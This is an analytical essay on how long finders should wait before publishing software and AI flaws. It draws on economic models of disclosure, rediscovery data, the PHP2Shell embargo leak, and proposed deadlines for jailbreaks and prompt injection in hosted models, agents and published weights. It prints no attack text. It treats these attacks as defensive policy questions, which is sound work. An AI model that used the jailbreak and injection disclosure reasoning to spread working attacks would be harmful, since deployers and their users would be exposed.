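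### What would settle the question for AI

A change to Anthropic's deadlines may soon provide better evidence about software. The ledger can't show how publication affects repair times, because Anthropic had let some serious flaws pass their 90-day deadline without publishing them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the maintainers of those projects 30 more days before Anthropic publishes the reports. From January 2027, Anthropic will also shorten the deadline for new reports to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Researchers could compare repair times before and after the change, though AI tools for writing patches will be improving over the same months.

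For AI systems, researchers would need a record of each flaw with the date the developer heard of it, the date and detail of any publication, and the date of every attempted fix. It would also need the developer's reason if it declined to fix the flaw, and the attack's success rate before the fix, just after it and some months later. Bounty platforms and coordinators already hold many of the dates. Outsiders can measure the success rates only if they keep their access to the model and the developer says which version it is running.

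The most convincing study would choose publication dates at random. A finder with many comparable flaws could publish half of them after 30 days and half after 90, leaving out any that could cause serious harm before a fix. A standard formula gives the number of fixes such a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

$$d\approx\frac{31.4}{(\ln r)^2}$$

where $r$ is the factor by which publication multiplies the momentary chance of a fix. For an effect as large as the one Arora and colleagues found, about 38 fixes would be enough. If publication raised the chance by only half, the study would need about 190. A single finder may struggle to collect that many, but an evaluation organisation or a large bounty platform could do it.

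An easier first step would be to retest the services of the 28 providers in the Whisper Leak case. Some providers had refused to act or hadn't replied when the details became public in November 2025. Retesting would show how many have since fixed the flaw, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show how many did so because of the publicity.

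## How long a vulnerability stays secret, and how long developers should have

Someone who reports a flaw privately usually sets a *disclosure deadline*, the number of days the developer has before the finder publishes. If the deadline is too long, attackers may find the flaw while the developer puts off the repair. But if the deadline passes before a patch exists, publishing reveals the flaw to every attacker while it can still be exploited.

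### A model of the deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out how a public body such as CERT should set the deadline to minimize the total cost to everyone. The body announces a deadline of $T$ days, and the developer then chooses the day $\tau$ on which it releases a patch.

A fast patch costs the developer more, because it has to take staff off other work, so its patching cost $C(\tau)$ falls as $\tau$ gets later. Users lose $l(s)$ if attackers can use the flaw for $s$ days before the patch arrives. $F(x)$ is the chance that attackers have found the flaw by day $x$. If the patch comes after the deadline, users' expected loss before the patch is

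$$L(\tau,T)=\int_0^T l(\tau-x)\,dF(x)+\bigl(1-F(T)\bigr)\,l(\tau-T)$$

The integral covers the cases in which attackers find the flaw on some day $x$ before the deadline and have $\tau-x$ days to use it. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which they haven't found it by day $T$, so they learn about it from publication and have $\tau-T$ days.

The combined cost to everyone is $C(\tau)+L$, but the developer minimises $C(\tau)+\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ is again its share of users' losses. Since $\lambda$ is normally less than 1, the developer patches too late. Each day of delay saves it money, while users bear most of the extra harm.

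Suppose users lose $100,000 a day once attackers know of the flaw, and the chance that attackers know of it rises by one percentage point a day. A patch costs $27 million divided by the number of days the developer takes, so $900,000 on day 30 and $450,000 on day 60. The combined cost to the developer and users is lowest on day 30, when one more day of delay would save the developer $30,000 and cost users an expected $30,000. A developer that bears one-eighth of users' losses prefers to wait until day 60.

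| Deadline | Day of the patch | Total cost to developer and users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $2.25 million |
| 47 days | 47 | $1.68 million |
| 30 days | 46.5 | $2.68 million |

After publication, each further day of delay costs this developer $12,500, one-eighth of $100,000. If the deadline is day 47, that is slightly more than the developer would save by waiting, so it meets the deadline. If the deadline is day 30, waiting still saves it $30,000 a day, so it misses the deadline and users spend more than two weeks exposed to every attacker, which can be worse than having no deadline.

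If the developer bore half of users' losses, missing the 30-day deadline would cost it $50,000 a day. It would then patch on day 30, and the total cost would fall to $1.35 million, the lowest possible. In general, if losses build up at a steady daily rate, a deadline set at the ideal date $\tau^*$ fully corrects the developer's delay when

$$\lambda \geq F(\tau^*)$$

The developer's share of the losses, $\lambda$, has to be at least as large as the chance that attackers already have the flaw on the ideal date. This is plausible for prompt injection in an office assistant, but for many jailbreaks $\lambda$ may be close to zero. In that case, publishing the attack at the deadline would do harm without speeding up the fix.

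Arora, Telang and Xu also considered workarounds, which are steps users can take to protect themselves before a patch exists. Suppose 80% of users in the example could protect themselves as soon as they heard of the flaw. The daily loss after publication would then be $20,000. Without publication, the expected daily loss passes $20,000 on day 20, so the best deadline falls from about 47 days to 20.

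However, the developer would now lose only $2,500 a day after publication, and it wouldn't patch until about day 104. The users who couldn't protect themselves would be exposed for 84 days, and the total cost would rise to about $2.14 million. Arora, Telang and Xu found more generally that workarounds call for a shorter deadline but can make society worse off, because users who protect themselves leave the rest in more danger.

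If the same assumptions hold, a finder should publish protective advice once the chance that attackers know about the flaw exceeds the share of users who can't protect themselves. This assumes the advice reveals the whole attack. Advice that reveals less can safely come sooner.

### How quickly other people find the same flaw

$F$ is the hardest quantity to estimate. Most of the evidence comes from *rediscovery*, the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else already knows about.

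The risk of an embargo depends heavily on how quickly other people rediscover flaws, as two invented rates show. If they find 10% of flaws within a year, at a steady pace, they find about 2.6% within 90 days. If they find half within 30 days, they find 87.5% within 90 days. The table gives the average number of days attackers would have a flaw during an embargo if everyone who rediscovered it were an attacker.

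| Illustrative rediscovery rate | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within a year | 0.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 50% within 30 days | 8 days | 52 days |

At the slow rate of rediscovery, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 gives attackers about one day less to use the flaw, which hardly justifies a rushed patch. At the fast rate, it gives them about 44 days less. But most people who rediscover a flaw are probably honest. If only one in ten is an attacker, the 52 days attackers would have under a 90-day embargo at the fast rate fall to about nine.

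Measured rates of rediscovery differ widely, and they predate AI tools that can find many flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days at a steady pace. The average vulnerability lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

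*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), found much higher rates among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other open-source software. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

The two studies counted different things. The vulnerabilities in RAND's study came from skilled specialists, who presumably kept the ones they expected to last, and the study could detect a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports about popular products that many people were examining. Their method also misses some rediscoveries, because once a developer fixes a flaw, nobody else has reason to report it. Neither study had data on what attackers knew.

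AI tools have probably made rediscovery more common since then. Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists duplicate reports among the problems of maintaining curl. They occur because several people run the same tools on the same code. A Samba developer told the oss-security list that people report perhaps a third of valid bugs more than once, but didn't give the time between reports, which is what a deadline depends on.

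Companies that report thousands of flaws could measure rediscovery. For each report, they would need the date somebody else reported the same flaw, or the date of the fix if nobody did. Anthropic already tracks its reports on a public dashboard, and maintainers could tell the company about duplicates. It would be reasonable to expect such figures from a company that shortens its deadlines because of rediscovery.

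The pace of discovery may also be very uneven. When a stronger model becomes available, many people can find flaws that nobody noticed for years, and they may all find them in the same month. So a flaw that has stayed secret since 2015 is not especially likely to stay secret for another 90 days.

No one seems to have measured how long flaws in AI systems themselves stay secret. A rewording that gets past a popular chatbot's safeguards is probably rediscovered quickly, since millions of people can stumble on it. A universal jailbreak that takes specialists months to find could stay secret for much longer.

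### Deadlines that finders set today

In the early 2000s, CERT normally gave developers 45 days, and many finders later settled on 90. In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, adopted more detailed rules that gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers were already exploiting it. If a developer fixed the flaw in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users could install the patch. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announced, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire.

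Anthropic is moving to 30 and 45 days because it believes two assumptions behind the old 90-day limit no longer hold: that fixes are written at human speed, and that rediscovery is unlikely. In Arora, Telang and Xu's terms, AI has made early patches cheaper and raised $F$, and both changes call for an earlier patch.

If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It allows more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

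The September 2025 version of OpenAI's policy for flaws in other people's software sets no strict timetable for publishing them. OpenAI normally waits for the developer's consent, but may publish if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or if the developer can't be reached or "has not acted with appropriate diligence". OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left the timetable open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. After another year and a half of the same progress in AI models, Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

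| Finder | Time to fix | If attackers are exploiting the flaw | Wait after a fix before publishing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero (2021 rules) | 90 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | No fixed limit | May publish | No fixed period |

An open-ended policy avoids the mistake of publishing a vulnerability two weeks before its patch is ready. But it puts less pressure on a slow developer, who can't tell when OpenAI will publish. A fixed deadline with a published list of exceptions seems better, because the developer can plan around it and outsiders can see when the finder has departed from it.

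All these rules cover flaws in other people's software, so they don't set how long someone who finds a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT should wait before disclosing it. In its bounty rules, Anthropic asks that person to get written permission before telling third parties, which could take much longer than the 30 days Anthropic will give an open-source volunteer. Transluce's 60-day limit is one of the few deadlines written for AI systems. An AI company that sets deadlines for others should accept similar ones for itself, with the same exceptions. Retraining a model can be as slow as changing a technical standard, but the developer can usually add a temporary safeguard much sooner.

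### An embargo that leaked: PHP2Shell

In October 2026 two vulnerabilities in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, tested how well a long embargo works when several groups can find the same flaw. PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the vulnerabilities let an attacker without an account run code on a server under the right conditions.

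An outside audit drew attention to one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. The developers worried that a fix would break other programs, and work stalled and restarted for months. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company Calif told the PHP team about both flaws on 11 August. Calif had a working exploit, and the team immediately made the fix its top priority. The exploit ended a delay of about two years, and no deadline had yet run out.

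OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws while examining PHP. The discoveries weren't entirely independent, because Calif began its audit as part of an OpenAI programme. Even so, several teams with similar tools found the same flaws within months, after two years in which nobody had reported a way to exploit them.

| Date in 2026 | Days since Calif's report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
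| 11 August | 0 | Calif reported the flaws |
| 17 October | 67 | Amazon recorded an apparent attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October | 70 | A forum post announced that fixes were coming |
| 21 October | 71 | Chainguard published the fix early, and PHP released it hours later |
| 22 October | 72 | The date originally planned for the release |
| 19 November | 100 | PHP released more patches, one of which completed an earlier fix |

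Information leaked several times during the embargo. A forum user posted news of the coming announcement without knowing about any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) describes how screenshots then spread on social media until the security firm watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit that revealed further details. The PHP team brought the release forward by one day and explained that it couldn't release sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix.

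Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, then published patched versions more than six hours before everyone else. This protected its customers, but it let attackers compare the old and new versions while other users had no patch. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) replies that those reports are unreliable.

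Their disagreement matters when choosing a deadline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) dates Amazon's sighting to four days before the patches. If it was a real attack, somebody outside the embargo knew about the flaw before the forum post, and a shorter embargo would have helped. If it wasn't, the flaw stayed secret for about ten weeks, even though several companies knew about it. The PHP team examined several supposed exploits on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

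The damage was smaller than many feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release. But by 30 October, website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026).

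The preparation probably contributed to this. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explained in Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the project releases source code, which Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others turn into the packages people install. The PHP team prepared fixes for versions it no longer supported, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts. Cloudflare and similar companies got time to write filtering rules, which protected sites whose owners hadn't yet installed the patch.

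A strict 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the release. Nobody can say whether a firm date would have made the team finish by then. If it hadn't, publication would have exposed most of the web before packages or filtering rules were available, as in the 30-day row of the earlier example. Anthropic's exception for software that is hard to deploy would probably have given PHP more time. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 9 November, 19 days after the release.

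Even after 71 days, the repair wasn't complete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of November's patches dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. This fits another finding by Arora, Telang and Xu, that a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch.

A finder choosing a deadline should count leaks as well as rediscovery, since attackers learn of the flaw either way. If an embargo has a 1% chance of leaking each day, it has a 26% chance of leaking within 30 days and a 51% chance within 71. The daily chance rises as more people receive the patch, so the organisers should leave the widest distribution until the last few days. They could also agree in advance on what would justify an early release, so that no company has to decide alone at short notice.

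### Red Hat's case against letting speed rule

Five days after the PHP release, Emily Fox of Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, defended the slower approach. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that AI's speed at finding flaws and writing exploits "cannot trump" a process that depends on people and trust. *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (MuyLinux, 2026) explains that specialists still have to confirm each finding, judge its real effects, develop a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. Faster machines don't create the trust that many organisations need to coordinate this work.

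PHP2Shell supports much of this. An AI tool could have written a patch in an afternoon, but the team still had to choose between fixes that each broke something, and dozens of organisations had to package the result. However, trust was also the weak point, since Calif and Chainguard were inside the embargo and both let information out.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article by Anil Madhavapeddy that takes the other side. He argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so embargoes protect people less than they used to, and projects need to patch and release faster.

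Red Hat prefers embargoes to last less than 30 days, and if one leaks, it publishes immediately so that customers know about the danger. But it objects to skipping checks and coordination just because a machine found the flaw quickly. The practical answer to both sides is to shorten the waiting rather than the checking. Finders can send a tested patch with the report, and distributors can automate their packaging.

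In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"*, Red Hat's Vincent Danen said that if attackers start a week before the flaw is public, "that patch almost doesn't matter". An organisation then depends on its other defences to block or slow the attack. This applies strongly to AI agents. A company that has already denied its email agent access to payroll files is safer throughout any embargo, whatever deadline the finder has chosen.

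### Deadlines for AI systems

No study has tested different deadlines for AI flaws, so the periods below are a judgement based on the model and on how each kind of system receives fixes.

| Affected system | Time before a public warning | When to publish the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model or agent | 30 days | After a retest with new wordings |
| Agent that customers must update | 7 days for the product's name, 45 for the type of flaw and the protections | 30 days after the update |
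| Published weights | 30 days | 30 days after a corrected release, but never for the most dangerous jailbreaks |

A hosted model can have a short deadline because the developer doesn't need anyone else to package or install the repair. Packaging and installation took up much of the time that PHP needed. The developer may not be able to remove the flaw within 30 days, but it can usually add a filter, restrict a tool or switch off a feature. Under a 30-day deadline, Microsoft's customers would have heard about EchoLeak in early 2025 instead of in June.

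The warning should leave out the wording of the attack. Users can do nothing about a jailbreak, but the finder can still put pressure on the developer by announcing that it has left a serious flaw open for 30 days.

A fixed waiting period after the fix makes less sense for a hosted model, since customers have nothing to install. The finder should instead retest the model with reworded versions of the attack, and publish the details only if those fail too.

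An agent that runs on customers' own machines is closer to PHP, because the developer has to write an update and customers have to install it, often through another company that has built the agent into its own product. Forty-five days is reasonable for one developer with one product. When several companies have to release the same fix together, the finder should wait up to 90 days before publishing the type of flaw, as long as the companies show progress and attackers aren't exploiting the flaw.

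Deployers of such agents can often protect themselves, so they should hear something early. Project Zero's practice of naming the product after a week lets them review the agent's permissions without learning what the flaw is. More specific advice helps them more but also helps attackers. One protection against PHP2Shell was to switch off a particular feature, and announcing that in August would have told attackers where to look. If four-fifths of customers could act on the advice, the earlier rule would favour giving that advice once there was more than a 20% chance that attackers knew about the flaw.

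When a model's weights are published, many copies will never be repaired. Ordinary software can also go unrepaired, and Greig cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. But criminals will deliberately keep a model they can jailbreak, so the loss from publishing the jailbreak, in Arora, Telang and Xu's terms, continues long after the corrected version comes out.

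Thirty days gives the developer of a model with published weights time to start on a corrected version and prepare filters that honest deployers can add. The public warning can then name the affected versions. For a prompt injection, the finder can publish the attack once deployers have had 30 days to switch to the corrected model. The finder should never publish the wording of a jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons, and Transluce's policy allows the finder to withhold it permanently.

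All three kinds of system also need the seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The rule is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software. The developer holds a hosted model's logs, so an outside finder may never learn about an attack unless the developer discloses it. With published weights, even the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

Finders can adjust a deadline when new evidence arrives. Suppose a finder considers the two illustrative rediscovery rates, 10% within a year and 50% within 30 days, equally likely. If somebody else reports the same flaw within 30 days, the chance that the fast rate is right rises from 50% to 98%. If nobody does, it falls only to about 34%, and that may be too low, since attackers don't send in reports. Developers are usually the only ones who see both reports, so they should tell the original finder about a duplicate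 straight away, and the finder should then publish sooner.

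## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

When a disclosure deadline expires and the finder publishes details of the flaw, attackers and defenders get the information at the same time. Which side gains more depends on what each already knew and what it can do with the information.

### When secrecy works

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain when each saying is right, by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

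| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army should keep a minefield map secret, because the enemy can use it and the army can brief its own troops privately. Openness works better when there are many defenders and nobody can reach them all privately or order them to protect themselves.

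Secrecy also becomes less effective after the first attack, because attackers who can easily try again soon learn what the hidden defence is. Swire thought this was why secrecy protects software less well than it protects a military base. A public chatbot is just as easy to probe, although its developer can notice repeated attempts and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

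A jailbreak of a hosted model is close to the military case, since the developer is almost the only defender and the finder can tell it privately. Prompt injection in a popular agent belongs under information sharing, because thousands of deployers need a warning that attackers can also use. A finder doesn't have to publish everything, though, and Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that supporters of disclosure had never recommended doing so. A warning about an agent can be close to the open-source case even if publishing the attack itself would not be.

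### Flaws with no cheap fix

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 text generator because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this reasoning relies on particular features of software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and it is easy to distribute. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a software flaw themselves.

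Attackers can use AI to exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. They compare this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

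The argument concerns research that people can misuse. It applies most strongly to jailbreaks of downloaded models, where the victims are strangers and nobody can impose a fix. Flaws in agents and hosted models are often easier to contain.

They also point out that publication is most useful to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. This zone is much wider for a jailbreak in plain language, which helps anyone who can copy text, than for a technical description of a software flaw, which mainly helps people who can program. Withholding a ready-made attack won't stop the most capable attackers, but it can stop many of the others.

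Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because everyone in a field could use it, and they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. The Linux kernel developers treat every bug found with AI as public. The objection weakens the case for doing so where it relies on other honest researchers being likely to announce the same bug, but the likelihood that attackers will find the bug still matters.

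Information about defences can help attackers too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards. A developer that publishes its prompt injection filter similarly lets attackers practise against it.

### The hacker's game and cheaper search

Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, models a game between a software vendor, its users and a hacker. "Disclosure" here means only that the vendor releases a patch for a flaw it has found. The vendor can instead leave the flaw unpatched and say nothing. Once a patch is out, the hacker can, at no cost, work out what it repairs and attack users who haven't installed it. Otherwise the hacker can pay to search for an unknown flaw, or give up.

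Searching is worthwhile only if

$$c_s < \delta V$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of a search, $\delta$ is its chance of success and $V$ is what the hacker gains by attacking every user. If searching costs more than that, the hacker gives up unless a patch reveals a flaw, so the vendor protects users best by releasing nothing. Disclosure can therefore be the best policy only when searching is cheap.

Cheap searching isn't enough by itself, because some users don't install patches. If the hacker responds to a patch by attacking those users, releasing it is better only when

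$$s + k < \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the total possible loss that would fall on users who don't install the patch, and $k$ is everyone else's cost of installing it, as a fraction of the same total.

Suppose attacking every user is worth $1 million to the hacker and a search has a 20% chance of success, so the expected gain from a search is $200,000. The hacker won't search if it costs $300,000. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, the hacker will search, and users are in danger even if the vendor releases nothing. But if $s$ is 30% and $k$ is 5%, withholding the patch is still better, because $s + k$ is 35%, which is more than the 20% chance that a search succeeds. For releasing the patch to be better, AI would also have to raise that chance above 35%.

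In 2019, Canann thought that searching for flaws was becoming more expensive and that vendors should therefore disclose less. AI-assisted search reverses that trend, but it also makes known flaws easier to attack. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to have AI compare patches and product versions than to look for new flaws. Canann's model already treats attacks on patched flaws as free, so it can't capture the effect of AI making them easier.

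For a hosted AI service, the dilemma mostly disappears because $s$ and $k$ are close to zero and the developer can fix the flaw without showing attackers a patch. The developer can then decide separately whether to tell the public. But with downloaded weights, $s$ can be large.

### Attacks before and after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003 and checked it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. They found attacks on only 44 of them.

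One study first compared how attacks on secret, published and patched vulnerabilities changed from one period to the next. Publishing a vulnerability without a patch appeared to add 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published one appeared to remove 0.48.

These two averages seem to be wrong because of a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign and some smaller errors corrected, publication adds about 0.27 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference. Almost all of the 0.27 comes from a figure of 2.38 attacks a day on secret flaws in the first period, which has a standard error of 2.22 and could easily be due to chance.

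Their other methods gave conflicting results about patches. A regression that followed each vulnerability over time showed 0.11 more attacks a day after publication and a further 0.17 after a patch. When they accounted for the time since each event, they found that attacks jumped after publication and then declined, and that patching a known flaw reduced attacks.

The timing of the first attack is more informative. It came 40 days after publication on average when there was no patch, and after 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Attackers were probably learning from the patches. (Honeypots count attempts rather than damage, though, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.)

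*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws that had more limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the potential targets. A summary of the study from Temple University's *MIS 9003* seminar adds that the total volume of attacks stayed the same but shifted earlier. Ransbotham and colleagues found a lower risk of exploitation and fewer attack alerts when flaws passed through brokers.

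Earlier attacks do more harm because fewer people have installed the patch. If attackers make 1,000 attempts while 60% of targets are unpatched, about 600 succeed, compared with about 200 when only 20% are unpatched.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied the effect of exploit code on 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, exploit code came out before the patch for about a third of vulnerabilities, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Companies also took longer to deal with these vulnerabilities, even after a patch existed. Releasing exploit code early therefore doesn't seem to make companies patch faster, though it may still lead developers to produce the patch sooner.

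The researchers offered another explanation for the head start. Published code helps antivirus companies recognise an attack, so it may have made existing attacks visible rather than caused new ones. The sample also contains only exploited vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often a published exploit leads to no attack.

Other figures suggest that attackers do not exploit most flaws that have public exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. During 2025, it added about 420 vulnerabilities with such numbers to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. Even if all 420 had public exploit code, they would make up only about 4% of the flaws that did. Some of the code was useless. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub because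 it contains no exploit code.

Serious criminals often don't need help from publication. More than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks were first identified because attackers were already exploiting them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### What the 1.4% figure leaves out

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count the next morning was 97,664, about twice the total for 2025. Attackers have consistently exploited about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, which might suggest that publishing one is nearly always harmless.

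VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number of new vulnerability records. This ratio can't show whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, because adding trivial records would lower it without preventing any attacks. The report counted 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, and about 30% of them had been public for more than a year. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has since halved, partly because the number of records has grown so quickly. In the latest half-year, exploited flaws rose by 10% and new records by 45%.

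Part of that growth comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, which is why Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, never divides one count by the other. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the flaws in the newest records, and nobody can count attacks that go unnoticed. Most importantly, the figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these flaws attackers would have exploited if nobody had published them.

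The number of flaws attacked soon after publication is a more useful measure. About 200 flaws became known targets within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with earlier periods, so the surge in publications had not yet brought a similar surge in early attacks. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports less reassuring figures from the company, which counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. One group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

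VulnCheck's data also give a rough idea of how often attackers know about a flaw first. Attackers had exploited 116 of the 495 flaws (23%) by the day of publication, but those 116 are only about 0.3% of the roughly 35,000 records published in those six months. Someone who finds a bug can therefore assume that attackers probably aren't using it yet if it is ordinary, but can't be as confident if it is one that attackers would badly want.

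Attackers had exploited 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that AI search is more likely to help defenders for now. However, these figures cover only reported flaws. Attackers who find flaws with AI keep them secret, so the figures are weak evidence of how many they have.

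### Published attacks on AI systems

Attackers reuse known flaws in AI products. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited vulnerabilities in such products in the first half of 2026, and its decoy machines recorded attacks on ten of them. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, stole passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed software that mines cryptocurrency and tried to reach other computers on the network.

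These look like ordinary break-ins through the software around a model, so the evidence from other software should apply to them fairly directly. The list is a poor guide to jailbreaks because they often have no CVE number and leave traces only in the developer's logs, if anywhere.

How long a published attack stays useful depends on how many vulnerable copies remain in use. In the honeypot study, the patched flaws that attackers still tried to exploit had been public for 868 days on average. Such attacks can still work because some people still run old versions. Users of a hosted model have no copies of their own to leave unpatched, so a published jailbreak should stop being useful much sooner, provided the repair also stops reworded versions. A jailbreak of a downloaded model may work for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

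### A warning, the details or a working exploit

Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent with a prompt-injection flaw, and the fix is a month away. If attackers have a working attack during that month and nobody takes precautions, the companies lose $10 million. Let $q$ be the chance that attackers already have the attack, $u$ the chance that publication gives it to them if they don't, and $a$ the share of companies that protect themselves after publication.

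If the finder stays silent, the expected loss is $10 million times $q$. If the finder publishes, it is $10 million times

$$\bigl(q+(1-q)u\bigr)(1-a)$$

so publication is better when

$$u < \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If attackers have a 20% chance of already knowing about the vulnerability and half the companies can protect themselves, the finder should publish only information that has less than a 25% chance of giving attackers a working attack.

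A finder could publish only a warning that names the product and the permission to switch off, add a technical description, or add both the description and a working exploit. Assume that attackers have a 5% chance of learning the attack from the warning alone, 40% if the description is added, and 95% if the exploit is added too. Assume also that security companies can use the description to protect 10% of the companies that would otherwise be exposed, and that the exploit raises this to 15%. The table shows the expected loss in millions of dollars.

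| Chance attackers already know | Companies that act on a warning | Silence | Warning | With technical detail | With working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 20% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

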